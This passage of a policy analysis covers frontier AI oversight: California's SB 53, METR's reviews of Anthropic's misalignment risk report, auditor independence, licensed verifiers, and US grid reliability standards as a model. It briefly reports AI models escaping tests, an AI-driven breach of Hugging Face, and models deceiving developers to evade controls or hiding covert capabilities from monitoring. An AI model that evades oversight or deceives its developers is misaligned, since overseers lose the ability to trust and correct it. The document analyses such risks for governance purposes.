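The auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework, but the law does not require the auditor to repeat any tests or judge whether the company's limits are safe. Company A's auditor would probably find no material departure, while Company B's would have to record one. Without a common minimum, better auditing makes it riskier for companies to make ambitious promises and does little to strengthen weak ones. The published reports could still help customers and researchers compare what each company had promised.

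### California's first year

There is no public count of the incidents that developers reported to California in 2026. The state has opened a portal for confidential reports, described in the Office of Emergency Services' *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, but the office does not have to start publishing anonymised annual summaries until 2027. There is no public sign that the Attorney General has sued anyone under the law.

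SB 53's effect on the number of published frameworks is hard to tell because the legislature found that the major developers already had them. California does not have to list the companies the law covers, so outsiders may struggle to tell whether a missing framework is a violation. New York and Illinois will require large developers to file disclosure statements and will publish the names of those that do.

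Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not consider the year's best-known incident, OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, reportable. This is a larger gap, since the attack sounds like the kind of event the state would want to know about.

This could happen because of how SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident". Three of the definition's four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Before passing the bill, legislators narrowed some categories to cover only incidents that cause harm.

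Excluding near misses was a mistake if the purpose of reporting is to learn about dangers early, because investigators can study near misses before anyone gets hurt. New York and Illinois use the same four categories as California, so their 72-hour deadlines would not apply to an incident outside them. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, earlier wrote a broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. According to Pho, Wiener now says that choosing the narrower law was a mistake.

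Ziosi and colleagues list other choices that California has yet to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should prioritise information about incidents. They also want the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it learns of serious incidents. Their views deserve weight because several of them have inside knowledge of the subject, though one has since joined Anthropic and another now works for the state office that receives the reports.

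The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invites public comments on who counts as a frontier developer and what counts as a frontier model. The department must recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027.

### Disclosure first, standards later

Supporters of these laws argue that governments need evidence before they can write good tests. Ziosi and colleagues write that acting too early could entrench bad policies, but waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. States can usefully require disclosure in the meantime.

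AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, likewise calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* adds that the field lacks agreed standards on dangerous behaviour, so reports can give policymakers the information they need to write better rules. Government laboratories often disagreed in the international joint tests, which supports this view.

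The objection is that a duty without a common test lets each company set its own standard, and that this also makes much of the evidence uninformative. A success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts the model had, and none of the laws requires developers to include that number in their summaries. Illinois calls for machine-readable summaries, which will make the results easier to collect but not to compare. A legislature could receive these reports for years without learning where to set a limit.

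California's first year gives some support to both sides. On 18 November 2026, less than 11 months after SB 53 took effect, California published recommendations for much stricter rules. It proposed that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards, and that companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It also proposed broader incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown. Newsom had already signed SB 813, which creates a framework for private organisations to verify AI systems.

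Disclosure rules did not stop California from considering standards, as some critics of light regulation might have feared they would. But the governor's office linked the proposals to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped from tests, and the public learned about the Hugging Face breach through means other than SB 53. The confidential reports may also have influenced officials, though outsiders cannot tell.

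Legislators introduced several bills on 7 December. In *RTFB*, a commentary on two of them, Mowshowitz (2026) supports one, AB 1, and argues that it brings SB 53 closer to "what it should have been in the first place". The bills still have to pass, and Congress could override state laws on AI development.

The states could answer much of the objection before they agree on a pass mark. They could require developers to report their test settings with every result. New York's office may be able to do this by rule, because its law lets it consider additional reporting requirements. A state could also require every large developer to run one common test in addition to the developer's own tests, though this would probably need new legislation. Developers could keep their preferred methods, and legislators could compare at least one set of results across developers.

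## Private auditors and proposals to license them

In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published a review of Anthropic's case that its models were safe enough. No law required Anthropic to allow the review. METR broadly agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence for it was weak.

### What METR reviewed and what it found

In one section of its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, was low as of July. The argument rests on eight claims. Some are about the models, which Anthropic thinks are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", and others are about its defences, such as monitoring how models behave when its own staff use them. Anthropic is less confident about the worst case, in which a model has a severe misalignment that affects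 everything it does and nobody knows. Anthropic thinks it would then be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR had seen more in its 2025 pilot review of an earlier Anthropic report, when it followed up on the drafts and obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation.

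The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That main reason weakens as models improve. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

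The doubt about detection matters most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider starts with a 10% suspicion that the risk is high. The company's methods produce a reassuring report 95% of the time when the risk is low, but also 70% of the time when it is high. After reading a reassuring report, the outsider should still put the chance of a high risk at about 7.6%:

(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.076

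If the methods missed a high risk only 5% of the time, the same report would lower the figure to about 0.6%. An auditor who checks only whether the report's conclusion is plausible cannot tell the outsider which situation applies.

The review had no legal effect, so Anthropic did not have to respond to it, improve its monitoring or withdraw a model. It could also have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they kept all their conclusions. But the public would probably never hear of a vetoed review, so published reviews are weak evidence of how often auditors and companies disagree.

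METR's reviews have no legal force, but they can influence a company. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates research, and METR expected the company to revise the public version.

### Evaluators inside the company

Five days before the misalignment review appeared, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work in its offices. They have company equipment and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up its veto over their findings, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can still demand redactions within set categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in each.

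METR published two documents on 5 November from an assessment with much greater access. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. They could challenge the company on this because they had seen a private version of the report and a lot of other internal data.

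The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits of the arrangement. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

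Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, which is an improvement, but they still cannot check METR's reasoning. METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The pace of a company's research is unusually sensitive commercial information, so other assessments may need fewer redactions. A neutral arbitrator could settle disputes about what is really sensitive. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator.

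Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the banks they oversee and the banks cannot dismiss them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, but those terms do not resolve the objection about authority.

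### What independence requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations formed in December 2025, has written a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent testing. As *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* summarises it, evaluators must at least be able to ask the model any question, and ideally examine its internals. They need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. They also need control over the scope, methods and presentation of results.

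If METR's October review counted as an evaluation, it would not meet the access condition, because the reviewers had only a document. Experts can find bad reasoning by reading a document, but they cannot find a test result that the company never recorded.

AEF-1 assesses one evaluation at a time. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* provides a framework that also covers whether evaluators can keep working on their own terms over the longer term. It separates "design authority", the power to decide what to test and how, from "infrastructure authority", control over the computers, data, money and model access. The paper applies this framework to 12 African evaluation projects and the international joint tests. Evaluators with design authority but no infrastructure authority never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small and the analysis relies on published documents, but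 the finding fits METR's position. Its staff can form their own judgements about Anthropic but need Anthropic's tools and models to do the work.

Financial ties are the most familiar threat to an evaluator's independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should not own equity in the company. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluations, though some have given it free model access and computing credits. The framework treats such credits as only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic has also engaged as an evaluator, is a more difficult case. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help large organisations adopt Claude, so Accenture has a commercial interest in customers trusting the model it is evaluating.

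Personal ties can matter too. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would often have to withdraw. Applying that rule strictly might leave nobody to evaluate frontier models, since so few people have the skills. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial relationships and that people wait before moving between a company and its auditor. Auditors could also disclose friendships and romantic relationships, and keep the staff involved off the relevant audits.

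A company that asks an auditor to verify a particular claim can leave its most doubtful practices out of that claim. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria and change the audit's scope when they find something unexpected.

Auditors also need protection from retaliation. Even if a company doesn't suppress a finding, it can end the auditor's access or invite a friendlier evaluator next time. A law could require continued access for a fixed term and forbid companies from dismissing auditors over their findings. Brundage and colleagues also propose "safe harbours", which would protect auditors from legal action over good-faith work if they followed established practice.

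### Levels of assurance

Two auditors can both report that they "found no evidence of serious risk" after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show this difference.

At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. AAL-1 matches best practice as of January 2026, when the paper appeared, and the paper's contributors recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI. AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on company statements and a broader look at the whole organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 go further, and at the top level an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can do this yet, and the contributors want companies to help pay for pilots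 and research to make it feasible.

METR's October review relied on Anthropic's own document, so it would rank low on this scale. The November assessment seems closer to AAL-2. With such labels, readers would have seen the difference without having to study each review's terms of access.

The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other groups that could gain work from compulsory audits. However, the scale somewhat limits what those groups can claim, because an auditor would have to state how little a cheap audit had established.

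Researchers disagree about what an audit should cover. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to a defined system, version and use, so an assessment of a model that drafts emails would not carry over to the same model screening job applicants. Each approach suits a different kind of evidence. An annual audit is adequate for checking how a board makes decisions, but a test of hacking ability may be out of date after the next model update. Brundage and colleagues accept that test results can go out of date, and propose that findings lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds.

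A more fundamental objection is that auditors may have little to audit against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra thinks outside investigators should mostly produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, instead of certifying claims. Other companies could then copy what works, outside scientists could dispute the interpretation, and everyone could see which evaluators were good. Cotra works on such investigations at METR but writes in a personal capacity.

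This objection is strong for misalignment but weaker for information security, where auditors can compare a company with established practices. It also makes Anthropic's redactions a bigger problem, because if METR's main contribution is evidence, a report without most of the best evidence loses much of its value, even if every conclusion is correct.

### A market in private regulators

The proposals so far leave the company free to refuse an audit. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out a compulsory alternative in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). It works in four steps:

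1. The government decides which outcomes companies must achieve.
2. Private organisations develop ways to achieve them and apply for licences as regulators.
3. Each company that the law covers must hire a licensed regulator and follow its rules, but may choose which one.
4. The government monitors the private regulators and can withdraw the licence of one that fails to deliver the outcomes.

Suppose the required outcome is that no released model gives a novice substantial help in making a nerve agent. One private regulator might have chemists spend two weeks trying to get such help from each model. Another might use automated tests and monitor how customers use the model after release. Both could get a licence if they persuaded the government that their methods worked. A developer would then choose between them on price, speed and convenience.

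Hadfield and Clark justify this by arguing that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for a fast-moving technology, and that companies should not be left to regulate themselves. Private regulators could pay high salaries, specialise and revise their methods without waiting for a legislature. Competition would reward whoever achieved the required outcome at the lowest cost.

It would also reward a regulator for being lenient, unless the government could tell leniency from efficiency. This is feasible when failures are common. If cars under one regulator crash twice as often as similar cars under another, officials will notice. Catastrophes are too rare for such comparisons. Suppose the government wanted 95% confidence that the yearly chance of a catastrophe at any one developer was below one in 1,000. If it relied only on the record, it would need about 3,000 developer-years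 without a catastrophe:

0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3,000

With ten developers, that would take three centuries. The government would have to judge private regulators on indirect evidence, such as near misses and repeat tests of AI models they had approved. It would need its own technical staff and at least one common test to do this, although the main attraction of licensing private regulators is that the state needs less expertise.

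### Independent verification organisations

American legislators have mostly taken up a narrower version of this idea. An independent verification organisation, or IVO, is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues think lawmakers should decide which systems need a check, because IVOs should not determine which risks justify regulation. They list four state measures that would create, test or study such bodies:

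| State | Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Lets the state designate qualified organisations as IVOs |
| Connecticut | HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | Starts a pilot with up to five IVOs |
| Virginia | HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | Lets a state commission study whether IVOs would be feasible and useful |
| Ohio | HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Would create a voluntary licence |

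To act as an independent verification organisation (IVO) under SB 813, an organisation must apply to California's Government Operations Agency and get the designation by 2028. Applicants must show expertise, independence and documented methods for evaluating AI. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

SB 813 omits Hadfield and Clark's third step because it does not require developers to hire an IVO. Illinois, by contrast, requires yearly audits but does not license the auditors. Bills in Congress would license auditors and require developers to use them. Connecticut's pilot comes closest to Hadfield and Clark's first step because its IVOs will assess systems against risk standards that the state sets.

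Companies need an incentive to join a voluntary scheme. An early version of SB 813 offered certified developers a legal defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Kalkar and colleagues list no such protection in their summary of the enacted law.

Legal protection would probably attract companies, and it has some logic because courts often ask whether a company took reasonable care, and a serious outside check is evidence that it did. But an injured person would have to overcome a certificate from a body that the company chose and perhaps paid. A complete defence would also weaken the company's reason to keep looking for problems after passing the check. If a legislature wants to offer protection, a presumption that the injured person can rebut would be safer than immunity. The company should lose that protection if it withheld information from the verifier or changed the model after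 the check.

Governments can encourage audits without affecting anyone's right to sue. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits from their own AI suppliers, with stricter requirements in areas such as health and defence. They also want governments to decide quickly which AI risks insurers may exclude from their policies. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prefer a strict auditor, whereas the developer may prefer a quick one.

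### When companies choose and pay their auditors

Even without a bribe, an auditor can be lenient because it wants to keep the client. The American accounting scandals of the early 2000s are the best-known example. Enron, an energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts from its investors. A strict audit would have put at risk the fees Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which in 2000 were $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, including consulting.

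The accounting profession had largely supervised itself until then. In July 2002, after the telecoms company WorldCom also failed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Firms that audit listed companies must register with the board, which sets auditing standards, inspects their work and can fine or bar them. It inspects the largest firms every year. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government regulator, approves the board's rules and budget, and fees from listed companies and brokers fund the board.

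The Act also barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and required them to change the partner in charge of each audit every five years. Auditors are now hired by a company's independent directors, not by the managers whose accounts they check. A similar consulting ban for AI would create problems for an evaluator that also helped to sell the model it evaluated.

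Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards.

The PCAOB's record is mixed. Its staff reported that 39% of the audits they inspected in 2024 had significant deficiencies, down from 46% in 2023. The board tends to pick riskier audits for inspection, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. In 2019 KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, agreed to pay $50 million after its staff learned from former PCAOB employees which of its audits the board planned to inspect, which was confidential, and revised some of the paperwork for those audits. An AI audit board that used secret tests would face the same risk of leaks, which is a good reason for waiting periods before its staff can join the firms it inspects.

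Accountants also have detailed rules on what counts as revenue or debt, and a PCAOB inspector can check an audit against them. An AI inspector would often have only the developer's own safety framework to check against, so the new board could enforce good procedure well before it could judge whether a model was safe.

Inspection leaves the company's choice of auditor in place, and that choice can distort results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a model is dangerous and any competent auditor has an 80% chance of noticing. A developer quietly hires three auditors, who work independently, and publishes only the most favourable report. The chance that at least one misses the danger is:

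1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

With one auditor, the chance would have been 20%. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. A simple addition would be to require developers to register every audit before it starts and disclose any they abandon.

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good experimental evidence that changing who chooses and pays auditors can help. Industrial plants there hired their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes how the researchers changed this for a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely than those under the old system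 to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The trial introduced the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

The repeat measurements worked because technicians could put an instrument in the same chimney and get a comparable reading. AI laboratories often cannot repeat measurements this way yet. A central fund would still remove the auditor's fear of losing a client, and a levy on developers could finance it without burdening taxpayers. Kalkar and colleagues treat separating payment from evaluation as one of the main design problems for IVOs.

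Reviewers can also depend on a company because they work for it, as happened with Boeing's 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some aircraft companies' employees carry out much of the certification work on its behalf, and Boeing employees with this role helped to certify the 737 MAX. The plane's flight-control software could push the nose down based on data from a single sensor, which contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. A House of Representatives committee that investigated found that some of these employees had known of safety concerns and had not passed them on to the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents said they had experienced what they saw as potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

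There was some reason to delegate, since Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than the FAA did, but their employer wanted the aircraft certified on schedule. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to individually approve employees who do delegated certification work and prohibited their supervisors from interfering with that work. METR's staff at Anthropic are in a better position because METR employs them, and they don't certify anything on a government's behalf. If a state later relied on embedded evaluators to enforce a law, they would need a way to report directly to the regulator and protection against losing their access for doing so.

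All these safeguards depend on a supply of competent auditors. Random assignment achieves little if only three organisations can do the work, and compulsory rotation might replace a good auditor with a bad one. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, has warned that evaluators need expertise suited to the system they examine and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. A government could start with compulsory audits of the few largest developers, pay for them through a levy and repeat a sample of the tests itself. That would give new auditors a reason to enter the field before the law required audits of many more companies.

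## How US electricity reliability standards became mandatory

AI auditors often have little to check a developer against except its own promises, and most developers can refuse the audit. American electricity companies had similar freedom until 2007, because their industry wrote its own reliability rules and nobody could fine a company for breaking them. The industry still drafts the rules and votes on them, but a federal regulator now approves them, and companies can be fined more than $1 million a day for a breach.

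### Rules without penalties

After a blackout across the north-east in 1965, utilities formed the National Electric Reliability Council in 1968, which later became the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) describes how the council turned its member organisations' criteria into voluntary rules. The council relied on peer pressure and self-interest for compliance. Power companies share one network, so one company's carelessness can black out its neighbours' customers.

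As the electricity market became more competitive in the 1990s, the council doubted that voluntary compliance would be enough. A panel it had set up recommended mandatory standards in 1997. In February 1999 its board approved draft legislation, with support from a broad coalition of industry groups. Members of Congress included the draft in several bills, but none passed.

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power, some of them for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) puts the cost in the United States at between $4 billion and $10 billion. The trouble began at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, when its alarm software failed and its operators didn't notice. Within two hours, three of its high-voltage lines shut down after touching trees that the company had let grow too tall.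 Other lines had to carry the extra power until they failed too.

One of the rules FirstEnergy broke required operators to run the grid so that it could survive the loss of any one major component, and to restore that safety margin within 30 minutes of losing one. Investigators found that just before the first of the three lines failed, the system could have survived any one of more than 800 such losses. After that failure, FirstEnergy did not restore the margin in time. NERC counted seven violations. FirstEnergy committed four, including a failure to warn its neighbours. The organisation that coordinated reliability in FirstEnergy's region committed two, and shared the seventh with a neighbouring coordinator.

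Trees had brought down the lines, but none of the seven violations concerned trees. NERC's rules did not specify what a company had to do about vegetation. The rules on operator training and backup control rooms also lacked measurable criteria.

NERC had no power to punish even clear breaches, and a company that failed an audit did not have to fix the problem. The Task Force blamed the industry at least as much as NERC for the vague rules, because industry members had drafted and voted on them. It called for mandatory compliance, backed by "substantial penalties".

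A year after the blackout, NERC's president was still waiting for Congress to act, according to FMLink's *NERC highlights progress one year after August 14 blackout* (2004). Congress passed the Energy Policy Act in August 2005, using the industry's text almost word for word. The blackout had created political pressure, and Congress already had a detailed proposal that most of the industry accepted.

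### Draft, approve, audit and fine

The Act let the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which had mainly regulated energy markets, certify one private organisation to write and enforce reliability standards. FERC chose NERC in 2006. The reliability section of the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation* requires the organisation to be independent of the companies it regulates but to give them fair representation in choosing its directors. Electricity users fund its work through charges, so it does not depend on Congress for its budget.

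A standard goes through five steps:

1. A team made up largely of industry experts drafts the standard. NERC takes public comments and holds a ballot, which normally requires a two-thirds majority.
2. NERC's board adopts the standard and files it with FERC.
3. FERC approves the standard or sends it back. It cannot rewrite the text, but it can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular problem.
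4. Six regional bodies audit the companies, which also report their own violations.
5. NERC or a regional body can fine a company, subject to review by FERC. FERC can also investigate and fine companies itself.

In 2025 the maximum fine was $1,584,648 per violation per day. A 90-day violation could therefore cost up to about $143 million, whereas the state AI laws cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million. Actual fines are usually far smaller, because the law requires them to reflect how serious the violation was and how quickly the company tried to fix it. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million, one of the larger fines, after a 2008 blackout in Florida.

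In March 2007 FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had proposed, and put off a decision on the other 24 until NERC supplied more information. Compliance became a legal requirement on 18 June, according to Certrec's *A Primer on NERC 693*. FERC thought many of the approved standards needed significant work and ordered changes to 56 of them, but the standards applied in the meantime.

By contrast, the EU postponed the legal duties for high-risk AI systems because the standards were late. FERC had an easier choice, since utilities had decades of experience with NERC's voluntary rules. Still, a regulator can enforce the clear parts of an imperfect standard while the industry improves the rest.

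### What makes a standard auditable

When FERC set out how it would judge proposed standards, it said each should have "a clear criterion or measure" of compliance and warned NERC not to settle for the "lowest common denominator" of existing practice. NERC's vegetation standard, FAC-003, shows how much difference a clear criterion makes.

| | Trees near power lines in 2003 | Under FAC-003 |
|---|---|---|
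| Who has the duty? | Grid operators, through a general duty to keep the system secure | Owners of the high-voltage lines that the standard covers |
| What is measured? | Nothing specific | The distance between the line and any vegetation |
| By what method? | None | Minimum distances for each voltage and altitude, and a yearly inspection of every line covered |
| Who checks? | Regional councils, which varied in how thoroughly they audited | Regional bodies, with NERC and FERC above them |
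| What follows from a breach? | No penalty and no duty to fix the problem | A plan to fix the problem, and possibly a fine |

An auditor can measure the gap between a branch and a line, and two auditors should get nearly the same answer. The line's owner must also complete all the work in its annual vegetation plan, and the auditor can check this by comparing the plan with dated inspection records and contractors' invoices. If a tree does touch a line, the line usually shuts down, which leaves a record.

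In 2013 FERC approved a new version of the standard but ordered NERC to collect experimental data on these distances. NERC lengthened them after the tests. An AI standard could similarly require the standards body to check whether the standard's limits are in the right place and report by a set date.

### Slow drafting and industry votes

In 2007 NERC expected to write most standards within 12 months and complicated ones within 15. First and Faugust report that the average was 21.7 months. After three years, NERC had dealt with only about 15% of the changes FERC ordered in 2007. Companies complained that drafting took their experts away from their normal jobs.

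The industry's vote caused some of the delay. In 2010 FERC complained that ballots had indefinitely held up one of the changes it had ordered. NERC then gave its board ways to break a deadlock, such as a conference followed by a second vote with a 60% threshold. The board first used this power in 2024, after the industry had repeatedly voted down a standard on how wind and solar plants should respond to grid faults. The companies disagreed about exemptions for existing equipment. NERC held a conference and revised the draft, which then passed, probably partly because the companies risked losing control of the text.

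The worst delay was over cold weather. After a freeze disrupted the grid in 2011, NERC began work on a standard but dropped it when one of its committees ranked extreme weather as a low priority. NERC issued voluntary guidelines instead. Damaging freezes followed in 2014 and 2018, and by 2019 a third of the generating companies in one survey still had no provisions for winter. In February 2021 a freeze in Texas led to the largest deliberate power cuts in US history, and hundreds of people died. NERC submitted its first cold-weather standards that June.

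FERC could have ordered a standard during those ten years but did not. A power to demand new rules is useful only if the regulator notices the danger and acts. Outsiders also applied little pressure. *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (Macey, Welton and Wiseman, 2024) says that NERC was only briefly in the news after the Texas blackout, and that public scrutiny faded as memories of the blackout did.

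FERC also found loopholes in a later set of cold-weather standards. The standards let companies declare themselves exempt for technical, commercial or operational reasons, and gave them 60 months to protect existing plants. FERC approved the standards in 2023 but ordered objective criteria for exemptions, a reviewer for exemption claims, and a shorter deadline.

### Paperwork and results

At first NERC and the regional bodies documented every violation with the same rigour. Companies reported more than 1,200 violations in 2008 alone, and a backlog soon built up. In October 2009 NERC sent FERC 564 proposed penalties for older and relatively minor violations. Of these, 541 were for zero dollars and the other 23 totalled $91,000.

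NERC has since moved to a risk-based system. Auditors concentrate on the companies and violations that could do most harm, and a small problem may need only a line in a spreadsheet. NERC has also retired dozens of requirements, some of which mainly made companies collect information or keep documents. FERC accepted most of this but repeatedly refused to let NERC stop publishing minor violations or reporting them to FERC. It does permit secrecy where publication could endanger the grid. An AI regulator could similarly withhold the details of a dangerous test but still publish that a company had failed to run it.

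It is hard to say how much the mandatory standards have improved reliability. Since 2005, no contact between a tree and a power line has started a cascading blackout. The worst incident caused by such contact, in 2007, cut off about 40,000 customers. First and Faugust, lawyers at FERC, write that the reason could be the standards or "sheer luck".

Luck is a serious possibility because large blackouts are rare. Suppose that trees would have caused one every ten years on average without the new rules. The chance of none in 20 years would still be:

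e⁻² ≈ 14%

There is better evidence that companies changed their practices, since they now inspect lines and report violations that they could previously ignore. But in the major blackouts of 2008 and 2011, as in earlier ones, one cause was that operators did not know enough about the state of their own systems. In 2024, 17 years after the standards became binding, FERC told NERC to develop comprehensive measures of its own performance. An AI standards body should collect such data from the start, including data from before its rules take effect.

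### Proposals for an AI version

In *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*, published in 2024 by the Washington think tank CEPA, Christopher Covino proposed the NERC model for AI developers. He expected Congress to find it more acceptable than a new agency that wrote the rules itself, and thought the Frontier Model Forum's work could provide a foundation. He conceded that the grid's system took decades to develop.

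The idea attracted more powerful supporters in 2026. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization" and named NERC as one example to follow. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a similar body. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing such a plan, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. The model for both Hassabis's proposal and the White House plan was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

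Google's proposal does not make clear whether developers could decline audits. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, writes that the proposed body would set safety standards and verify "independent, voluntary audits". New Project Media's *Google white paper outlines regulatory path for AI energy infrastructure* reports that the body would verify compliance before the most advanced models reach the US market. If developers could decline the audits, the scheme would be much like the voluntary council of 1968. NERC's audits became compulsory because the voluntary system had failed.

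*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) offers the most detailed design. Every developer with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join. Most of the board would be independent of the industry, and a levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the work. Thomas wants a federal supervisor with stronger powers than FERC's. The SEC can change the rules of the bodies it supervises, but Thomas writes that FERC can demand a standard without being able to impose consequences for an inadequate response. This slightly overstates FERC's weakness, because the law lets it take "necessary or appropriate" action against NERC to enforce an order. Still, Thomas's supervisor could write a standard itself if the industry missed a deadline, which FERC cannot do.

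In 2025 the Washington Examiner published a case for abolishing FINRA and similar private regulators, which it described as opaque, unaccountable organisations with powers that belong to government. Its later article *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argued that frontier AI might be an exception because it moves faster than federal rulemaking. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) outlined a system in which independent technical organisations would write evaluation standards, accredited evaluators would test models, and a federal agency would oversee both. The standards would not need to cover every model.

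Competition law is another obstacle. *Governing AI Without Agencies* identifies it as the main legal limit on self-regulation, because rivals who agree on when to release their products may look like a cartel. Thomas proposes that Congress exempt cooperation on safety.

### How similar are AI and the grid?

The physics of electricity is well understood, so two engineers who simulate the loss of each of 800 components using the same data should get the same result. In the first international joint AI test, by contrast, government teams disagreed widely on a simple reading test. A safe distance between a branch and a power line also stays safe for years, while a hacking test for AI can become too easy within months.

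This objection is weaker for NERC's cybersecurity standards, because attackers adapt. FERC approved the first version in 2008 and ordered 106 changes, and NERC has kept revising them since. The standards mainly require companies to have particular protections and procedures, which auditors can check without predicting the next attack. An AI body could likewise start with procedural duties, such as securing models against theft, before setting limits on dangerous capabilities.

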